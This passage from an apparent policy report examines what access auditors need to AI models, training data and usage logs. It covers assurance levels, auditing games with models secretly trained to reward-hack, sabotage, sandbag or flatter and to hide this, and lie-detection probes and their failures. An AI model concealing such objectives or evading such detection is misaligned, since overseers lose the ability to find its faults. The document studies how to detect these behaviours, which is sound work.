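The scheme gives negotiators a shared vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to how much access a particular question requires, because its suggested uses depend on how new or risky the model is. Researchers may need activations to answer a question about a minor update, while queries may be enough to measure hiring bias in the most capable model. Charnock and colleagues describe the scheme as a menu from which a company might offer deep access to the model but little information about it, or the reverse.

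In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start instead from how confident the reader of an audit needs to be. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the conclusions depend on trusting what the company says.

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and examines one system through an API, with limited internal information. It can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, but the evaluators take most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and evaluators get grey-box access. They read records of decisions, interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This should reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 adds white-box access, years of continuous monitoring and the authority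 to examine anything. AAL-4 is meant to detect deception even by a determined company, and includes checks on the computer hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, all very uncertain, are roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Many of the group work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

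An evaluator can study a model's weights in full and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, for instance because the company uses a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the evaluator has treated one part as if it stood for the whole. Deeper access to the same part does not correct this error.

The two scales define their levels differently. AAL-1 includes the raw scores behind the model's outputs, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. AAL-2 includes samples of training data, which AL2 does not. An access agreement should therefore list what the evaluator will get rather than just cite a level.

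### Searching for a planted objective

An auditing game tests how much access helps investigators. Researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing high marks from the system that grades it in training instead of doing what people want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model.

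Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

This is weak evidence for deeper access. Only one team was limited to an API, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which matters to anyone who can negotiate for only one of them.

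A planted fault may also be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that emerged over the whole of training might be spread more thinly. A game with only one model, which is known to be faulty, also can't show how often investigators would wrongly find a fault in a sound model. A later blind game at Anthropic addressed this by mixing three models that had learned to sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models didn't try to hide, so the game tested only the basic case.

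People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that attempt the Marks game in place of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues later built 56 models for an AI agent to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. There were four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

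With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models with the more effective training against confessing.

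Access to internals was of little use to an investigator that couldn't interpret them. One model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to coding problems. A tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have understood the clue, so the result is better evidence that evaluators need time and skill to benefit from white-box access than that such access has little value.

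"Black-box" access here also includes control over the exact text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't allow. The most successful tools depended on this control, for example to make the model write the user's next message or to supply the first words of its reply. Evaluators who negotiate for black-box access should ask for this control explicitly.

The access needed also depends on the kind of fault. Flattery shows up in everyday replies, so the investigator reliably found it through chat. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, looks like a real lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) compared ten ways of detecting it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, the comparison showed that black-box access was not enough.

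### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether more queries or more computing power can make up for shallower access. They replaced the human evaluator with a small neural network, called a probe, that receives whatever an evaluator could observe and outputs a verdict, such as how likely a reply is to be a lie. They varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents computing power. They trained 64 probes for each combination and scored them on examples left out of training. Where two combinations give the same score, an evaluator can trade one resource for another.

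**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, so they could work out each one's true gap. They measured the probe's performance by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap $\hat{\Delta}_i$ and the true gap $\Delta_i$ over $N$ test cases:

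$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i\right|$$

An error of 0.05 means the estimates were off by five percentage points on average. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an evaluator can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them.

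In the second task, a hypothetical dishonest developer answers an evaluator's query with the model's response to a different query. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, they substituted a similar one to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The score for this task is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score $s$ to a randomly chosen dishonest response than to a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

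$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{dishonest}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks responses. An evaluator who wants to act on the scores still has to choose a cut-off, and if dishonest responses are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A bare yes or no retains no details of the input that produced it. Giving the probe the model's raw output score as well raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, raised it further. The last layer added 0.06 and the first added 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input and probably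 keeps details that later layers lose. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe received more than predictions.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that includes probes with very little data. The result also depends on how careful the cheat is. When the researchers picked the nearest query with the opposite answer without matching the confidence, the raw output score alone detected the cheating almost perfectly. A more careful cheat could also try to fake the internals. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, but an evaluator who receives activations from the developer still has to check where they came from.

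The third task was to detect lies by four language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Each transcript contained a question about whether a statement was true and the model's reply. In some cases, the model had been instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

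| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Using one hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without the layer. Using the layer with all 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98. Further layers added little, so an evaluator who wanted to detect this kind of lie could have asked for one layer and left the rest of the model private. Making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

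The 0.90 is already a grey-box result, because it includes output probabilities. A strictly black-box evaluator with 3,000 transcripts would have scored 0.86. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between models. For Qwen, an evaluator scored 0.98 with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer, but 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. For Gemma, both scores were 0.93. For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer did better, at 0.88 to 0.85. An evaluator can't know in advance which of these models a new one will resemble.

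With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training examples but 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, a user with harmful aims asked a multiple-choice question and the model deliberately picked a wrong option. There the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Probes given only the text and output probabilities did better, at 0.57 and 0.56 respectively. Adding training transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie for every probe that used hidden layers.

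The likely reason is that the researchers produced the lies by instructing the model to deceive. The probes never received that instruction, but the model's activations may contain traces of it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise those traces. If so, some of the hidden layer's apparent value came from the design of the experiment, and a model that lied without being told to would be harder to catch. An evaluator might then gain more from examples of many kinds of lie than from deeper access.

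Charnock and colleagues hold that different kinds of access can't replace one another. In their example, even with the full training data, black-box tests will probably miss a backdoor that white-box methods could find. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can be interchangeable. Both can be right, depending on the question. More queries improve an estimate of something the outputs already show, but they can't recover information the outputs lack, as the swapped responses demonstrate.

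The exact exchange rates shouldn't go into a contract or a standard. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to weights, fine-tuning or training data. Their procedure may be more useful than their numbers, because researchers can run it on open models before a negotiation to find out which layer or how many queries would make a difference to their question.

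### From a question to a request

Evaluators often do better to request access in stages. If black-box tests show that a model can carry out an attack, the evaluator needs no deeper access. If the model fails, the evaluator needs fine-tuning access or activations to find out whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it. An agreement should provide for this second stage from the start, since a developer has little reason to grant it once the first results look good.

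The number of queries follows from how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, with independent results that each have variance $v$, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,v}{m^2}$$

For a task that a model either completes or doesn't, $v$ is at most 0.25, so about 100 attempts are enough to estimate the success rate to within 10 percentage points. For pairs of job applicants who differ only in name, $v$ is roughly the share of pairs that get different answers. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's test of GPT-3.5-turbo, that share was 5.8%, so a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 2,200 pairs, or 4,500 queries.

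The table applies this to four questions a regulator might ask. The figure for lies comes from Goyal and colleagues' experiment and is only a starting point.

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Queries | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring model say yes less often to one group? | Black-box, with realistic job details in the prompt | About 4,500 for a margin of one point | The outputs contain the answer, and internals add little precision |
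| Could a model carry out a certain cyberattack if its safeguards failed? | AL1 if it succeeds; AL2, with fine-tuning, if it fails | About 100 attempts at each task | Refusals and filters can hide an ability, and fine-tuning may bring it out |
| Does a chatbot tell users things that it represents internally as false? | Grey-box: output probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output | Up to 3,000 labelled transcripts, covering several kinds of lie | One layer gave most of the benefit, but probes trained on one kind of lie often missed others |
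| Did the company follow its own rules before a launch? | Outside-the-box: decision records, internal test results and interviews with staff | None for the decisions; enough to rerun a sample of the tests | The answer lies in what people did, which no query to the model can reveal |

A reader who had no part in the negotiations can often tell from the finished report that the access was too shallow:

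- The report states that evaluators found no evidence of a behaviour, but gives no estimate of how likely their tests were to find it. A trial on a model with a planted fault would supply one.
- Evaluators could not tell the model's refusals from the filter's.
- The result changes when someone rewords the prompt or adds realistic detail, as the measured hiring bias did in Karvonen and Marks's study.
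- A detector has been through tests only on the kind of failure that its builders trained it on.
- Important facts rest on the company's word. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, as Charnock and colleagues record.
- The conclusion is about the company, but the evaluators examined a single model, or nobody confirmed that it was the version in use.
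- Evaluators could not query the system at issue. Goyal and colleagues note that this happened in the outside investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Evaluators should also publish what they asked for and did not get. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide, with a fair process for settling disputes. For example, an evaluator who could not see the release records would report that the company had failed to show that it followed its rules.

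## Access to training data and usage logs

An evaluator can have all of a model's weights and still not know what data it was trained on. If the model reproduces a newspaper article word for word, the article was almost certainly in the training data, but it may have been there even if the model doesn't reproduce it. The same is true of someone's home address or a medical record. Evaluators need the data itself to establish whether a developer copied a particular work, whether the data includes illegal images or private details, which groups and viewpoints dominate it, and whether it contained test questions.

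Usage logs, the stored conversations between people and a released model, show how people use the model and what goes wrong when they do.

### From a summary to a full copy

Access to data comes in several forms, and each suits different questions.

| Form | What the researcher gets | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The developer's description of its sources, their sizes and their dates | Which kinds of material went in, and whether users' own data did | Whether a particular work is there, and whether the description is true |
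| Searchable index | A tool that looks up phrases, web addresses or file fingerprints | Whether a given article, name or test question is there, and how often | Altered or translated copies, and anything nobody thinks to look up |
| Sample | A random selection of records | How common something is, and who is well or poorly represented | Rare items and particular works |
| Supervised inspection | The data and analysis software on a computer that the developer controls | Most of the above, plus questions that come up during the search | Whatever the time, software and secrecy rules prevent; other teams can't repeat the work |
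| Full release | A copy of the dataset | All of the above, with results that anyone can check | What the developer removed before release |

Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a minimum for the first form. A developer would list every dataset it used, with its size, its purpose, where the material came from and the conditions under which it was obtained. Hugging Face concedes that this isn't enough to hold a developer to account, but without it outsiders don't know what to ask for next.

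The rarer an item is, the more records researchers must sample to find one. In the image dataset described below, researchers confirmed 1,008 links to illegal images among about 5.85 billion, or one in 5.8 million. A random sample of a million links would have had an 84% chance of containing none of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the researchers would have had to sample about 17 million links. A sample works well for questions such as how much of a dataset's text is in Swahili, but finding rare or specific items requires an index or the whole dataset.

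### LAION-5B

LAION, a nonprofit, built LAION-5B so that researchers outside large companies could train and study image models. LAION (2023) describes it as more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each entry pairs a link to an image with text, and the dataset contains no images. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it.

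Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used lists of hashes, short fingerprints computed from known abuse images, which child-protection organisations maintain. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after someone resizes the picture. Thiel also searched for images similar to the known ones and ran classifiers to flag new candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for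 Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

samleecole's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* gives the count as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. It had filtered the links before release, and 404 Media reported that its leaders had earlier discussed the possibility of such material getting through. LAION complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. A researcher who finds something similar should tell the dataset's owner first, unless there is reason to expect a cover-up.

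The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared eight months later with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) explains how the small organisation checked the whole collection without opening any suspect links. In early 2023, after a study of how attackers might tamper with datasets, it had computed a hash for each image to prevent anyone from inserting false ones. It compared these with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 were dead. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information, though it could confirm only some of those.

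The figure of 2,236, which LAION calls an upper bound, covers only images the organisations already knew about. It excludes new images that aren't on any list, and LAION's hashes would also miss resized copies of listed ones. LAION concluded that the best filters of the time couldn't guarantee a clean dataset, and recommended that anyone who collects images from the web get hash lists from these organisations.

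Thiel could not have done this with a closed dataset, because matching requires the links, the images or their hashes, and only the developer has them. Testing the finished model would not have been a substitute, because an abusive output doesn't prove that abuse images were in the training data. A model may be able to produce one by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. Producing such an output would also be a crime in many countries. A developer could let an outside body run a hash check on a closed dataset without showing anyone an image, but no outside body can do so without the developer's consent.

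Full release also has a drawback, because LAION could withdraw its own copy but not copies that others had already downloaded. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up but wanted "tainted models" withdrawn as well. One of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, remained easily available until the week of the re-release.

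### Public summaries in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content using the European Commission's template. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Developers must list their main datasets, and large companies must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by volume. A publisher can therefore learn that a developer scraped its site heavily, but not which articles the developer kept.

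Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, describe a Mozilla-supported study that graded the five training data summaries they could find. Four passed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got top marks throughout, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form, and some companies had offered only a paragraph or two alongside other documents. Five summaries, mostly from developers who favour openness, are weak evidence of the industry's average quality, but small teams managed to produce them, which weakens the complaint that the task is too hard. The Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026, which probably explains some of the missing summaries.

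Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and the approximate number of data points. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. It need not list individual works. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels its speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

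Neither law gives an outsider a way to check a summary against the data. A regulator or court would have to look inside.

### Inspecting training data under a court order

Courts have allowed access to training data in copyright cases. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that in September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on terms for examining its training data, and a magistrate judge soon adopted them. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never before let an outside party see the data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes a computer without internet access at OpenAI's San Francisco office, for visitors who signed a log and a non-disclosure agreement.

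Anthropic accepted similar rules in a case that other authors brought against it. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) sets them out in enough detail for someone to adapt them for research:

1. The inspectors give five business days' notice of a visit and name each new visitor three days ahead.
2. Visitors show photo identification and sign in. Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside.
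3. The computer holds the data, a directory describing them, and Python with four common packages for analysing data and text. Inspectors can add other software if they supply it five days in advance and Anthropic doesn't object.
4. Inspectors may take notes on a separate computer but may not copy data into them. Anthropic's staff may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent recording or copying.
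5. To take a passage away, inspectors save it to a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. Anthropic has five business days to supply a copy or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

Invited researchers cannot appeal to a judge in the last step, so their agreement should name an independent person to decide disputes. They also need permission to publish, since everything the lawyers write down stays confidential.

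Inspection can lead to deeper access. In the California case, OpenAI offered the authors a limited arrangement involving 20,000 words and argued that handing over an entire dataset would be burdensome and less secure. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete English Colang dataset, but kept its size and technical details under seal and required a new security protocol.

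The New York Times and other publishers had a harder time in their own case against OpenAI in New York. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data, and proposed that the publishers search it themselves in a room in San Francisco. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They write that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, stopped their searches and, in November, erased all their programs and results from one machine. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

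OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives another account of the erased results. According to OpenAI, the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times team was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to repeat its searches. Even on that account, the team lost work because nobody had agreed where to save it.

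In the larger dispute, the publishers allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, through an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and hid this for two years. They rely on testimony an OpenAI witness gave in April 2026, at a second deposition the court ordered because the witness had been ill-prepared for the first. The public version of the motion redacts most of that testimony. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the publishers mischaracterise events and object to routine practice in a hard-fought case.

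### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles for real users. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and settled for a sample of 20 million. An August 2025 agreement, reported by MLex, also gave them counts of how often various keywords appeared, without linking the counts to particular chats or users. Such counts are an easy way to find out whether a larger request is worth making.

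According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable form for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. The court at first declined to make OpenAI keep everything (Wang, *Order*, 2025), but in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The two sides ended this ongoing duty by agreement in October (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). The publishers say that deletions continued despite the order, and that OpenAI therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, plus 731,402 more because of a processing error. If deleted chats differ from those that users keep, the replacements bias the sample.

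In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected. It produced them in December, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge put at over a thousand per conversation, and she called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in late January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. In March the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reciting copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

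The publishers say that 78 million of these were a collection that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details by June 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that this collection had been on the inspection computer since April 2025. The publishers had spent months fighting for data that were in principle already available to them, because nobody had told them what the files were.

Most of these problems would be just as likely in a voluntary study. Someone negotiating supervised access should get the following in writing before the first visit:

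- a directory that explains every dataset on the machine;
- a statement of what searches the developer has already run on the data, and with what tools;
- a successful trial of the researchers' software, and a place to save results that the developer won't clear;
- a copy of the agreed sample, set aside before routine deletion reaches it, with a record of anything that replaces a missing item;
- a test of the redaction tool on a few thousand records, which the researchers check before the developer processes the rest.

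### Research on how people use AI

A court can order a company to produce logs for a lawsuit, but a researcher studying how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice cannot. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington, argues for research access. Red teaming shows what could go wrong, but policymakers also need to know what does go wrong, and how often, to set priorities. Outsiders can't observe chatbot conversations as they can social media posts, because the conversations are private.

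One of Nicholas's examples is Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, after researchers found that leading chatbots often got voting rules wrong. Nobody outside Google could tell whether this protected voters or cut them off from useful information, because they didn't know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked.

Nicholas proposes three ways to share the data. Users can donate their own chat histories, which raises few privacy problems but attracts people with unusual interest or technical skill. Companies can publish statistics on sensitive uses such as health care, but they would choose the questions and methods. Companies can also give researchers direct access to logs or run queries for them. This third option would be the most informative, but Nicholas doubts that technical protections can yet make direct access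 safe enough.

Anthropic tried the last approach, running queries on researchers' behalf, in 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software grouped similar answers and discarded groups with too few users or conversations. The researchers received the description and size of each remaining group, and were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

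That figure depends on what Claude judged to be consequential, and the researchers could not check it against the conversations. They could test their questions only on WildChat, a public collection of chats in which casual and creative use is more common than in Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) records that staff removed one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced false descriptions. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, so they should always allow the answer "nothing".

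The pilot also left out business customers, and Anthropic chose partners it already knew. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly those describing ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. The method suits common patterns, but it could miss a rare, serious harm because the software drops small groups to protect privacy.

### Copyright, privacy, competition and size

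Developers have a reasonable complaint about copyright, because publishing a list of what they copied could expose them to years of expensive litigation even if they believe the copying was lawful. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and cites two rulings from June 2025 that favoured Anthropic and Meta. Blankvoort and colleagues list avoiding liability as one reason developers became more secretive.

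Keeping training data secret doesn't settle whether the developer copied it lawfully. In the Anthropic case, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The answer therefore depended partly on where the files came from, which only the company's data and records could show. Developers are right that releasing a full dataset could itself infringe copyright. Publishing links, as LAION did, reduces that risk, but links stop working, and later researchers then can't repeat the work. Letting researchers inspect the data under supervision avoids distributing copies.

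OpenAI's best privacy argument was that almost everyone in the sample of 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers conceded that at most 0.006% of the conversations, or 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT recites their articles. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a story can identify someone even after software has removed the names.

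Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang ruled against OpenAI, finding that the company hadn't shown how users were at risk once it had removed identifying details and a court order restricted who could see the logs. A senior judge upheld the decision in January 2026. There is also a statistical argument for disclosure, because a researcher who wants to learn how often a chatbot copies articles has to count the conversations in which it doesn't.

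Researchers shouldn't rely too heavily on these rulings, which concern what one party to a lawsuit owes another. Totals are enough for most studies, and the evidence on their privacy is encouraging. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify anyone from the pilot's results. The team identified no one, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response. A longer or better-funded attack might reveal more, and the test covered only these summaries, not logs with names removed.

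A third concern is that disclosure could help competitors. A rival could learn from a list of sources what to license or scrape, and Nicholas notes that rivals could use leaked conversations to recreate a product cheaply. Both risks depend on how much detail is disclosed and to whom. The public can see the names of the main sources while inspectors under a confidentiality agreement see the contents, and group totals from a usage study would be of little use for copying a model. The trade-secret claim is harder to answer for filtering methods and the exact mix of data, but the California court sealed those kinds of details and still granted access.

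Finally, the data are enormous. OpenAI's witness told the court in 2025 that searching the logs for specific content would require a costly new system that engineers would have to design and maintain. No one could read through all the data, and even an honest developer may well lack a tool that fits an outsider's query. But most questions require only matching or counting. LAION, which has few resources, was able to compare billions of entries with 16.2 million hashes only because it had already computed its own hashes. A developer that builds an index while assembling a dataset can answer later requests at a small fraction of the cost of starting from scratch, so a standard could reasonably require the index at that stage.

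## Access to models and weights

Researchers need access to a model to find out how it will answer a question that nobody has asked it, because they can't learn this from training data or usage logs. There are seven ways to get that access.

| Way in | What it permits | What it costs | How the work can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat or API | Queries to released models, with safeguards on | Nothing, or the price per token | A filter or another model answers; the developer retires the model |
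| Subsidised account | The same, with free credit | An application and a wait | The credit runs out, or the topic doesn't qualify |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Tests of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Vetting and a sealed test environment | The model acts on real systems |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that can bring out hidden abilities | Training fees and good examples | The developer closes the service |
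| Unreleased or base model | Tests before launch, or before safety training | A confidential agreement | The released model differs from the tested one |
| Supervised white-box work | Study of activations and gradients | Time from the developer's staff | Too little time, or tools that don't run on the developer's system |
| Published weights | Any experiment, for as long as someone keeps a copy | Hardware and skill | The findings don't hold for the closed model at issue |

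### What developers currently offer

Even paying customers can't assume that the model they chose is the one that answered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's leading models, explains that safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to an Opus model instead. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. A researcher who overlooked the fallback could publish Opus's score under Fable's name, so researchers need to record which model wrote each reply they store. Filters can also change the user's prompt. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of the image generators in OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini, which added a request for diversity to prompts for pictures of people. Tests for bias in those products therefore measured the combined effect of the model and the added text.

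Researchers have also lost some control over the randomness of models' replies. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed this setting and two related ones from its API in October 2026. Bucknall and Trager had asked for more such control. Without it, a second team that sends the same prompt may get a different reply, so it can only compare rates over many replies.

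Subsidised accounts give access to the same released models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a grant of $1,000 in API credit for research on safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Staff review applications once a month, sometimes receive thousands in a week, and don't explain refusals. OpenAI gives up to $1,000 in credit, which expires after a year. It reviews applications once a quarter and accepts research on subjects such as fairness and effects on society. Both companies' usage policies still apply, so researchers who deliberately provoke harmful output can lose their accounts.

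Anthropic and OpenAI both vet people for access to model versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. OpenAI announced two tiers of access for approved cyber defenders in its *Changelog* in August 2026, and in November it added GPT-6 Cyber, for reproducing vulnerabilities in authorised test environments. These programmes are for people using a model for security or biology work, so someone who wants to study how dangerous the model itself is may not qualify, and would then need an evaluator's agreement.

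Ordinary customers are losing access to fine-tuning. In 2024 many APIs allowed some fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model, and Anthropic offers fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud. Soon only evaluators with special agreements and people who study open models will be able to fine-tune models freely to look for hidden abilities.

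Developers share unreleased models with a small number of testing partners, including government institutes. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. An agreement should therefore require the developer to identify the tested version and to let the evaluator repeat a few tests on the final one.

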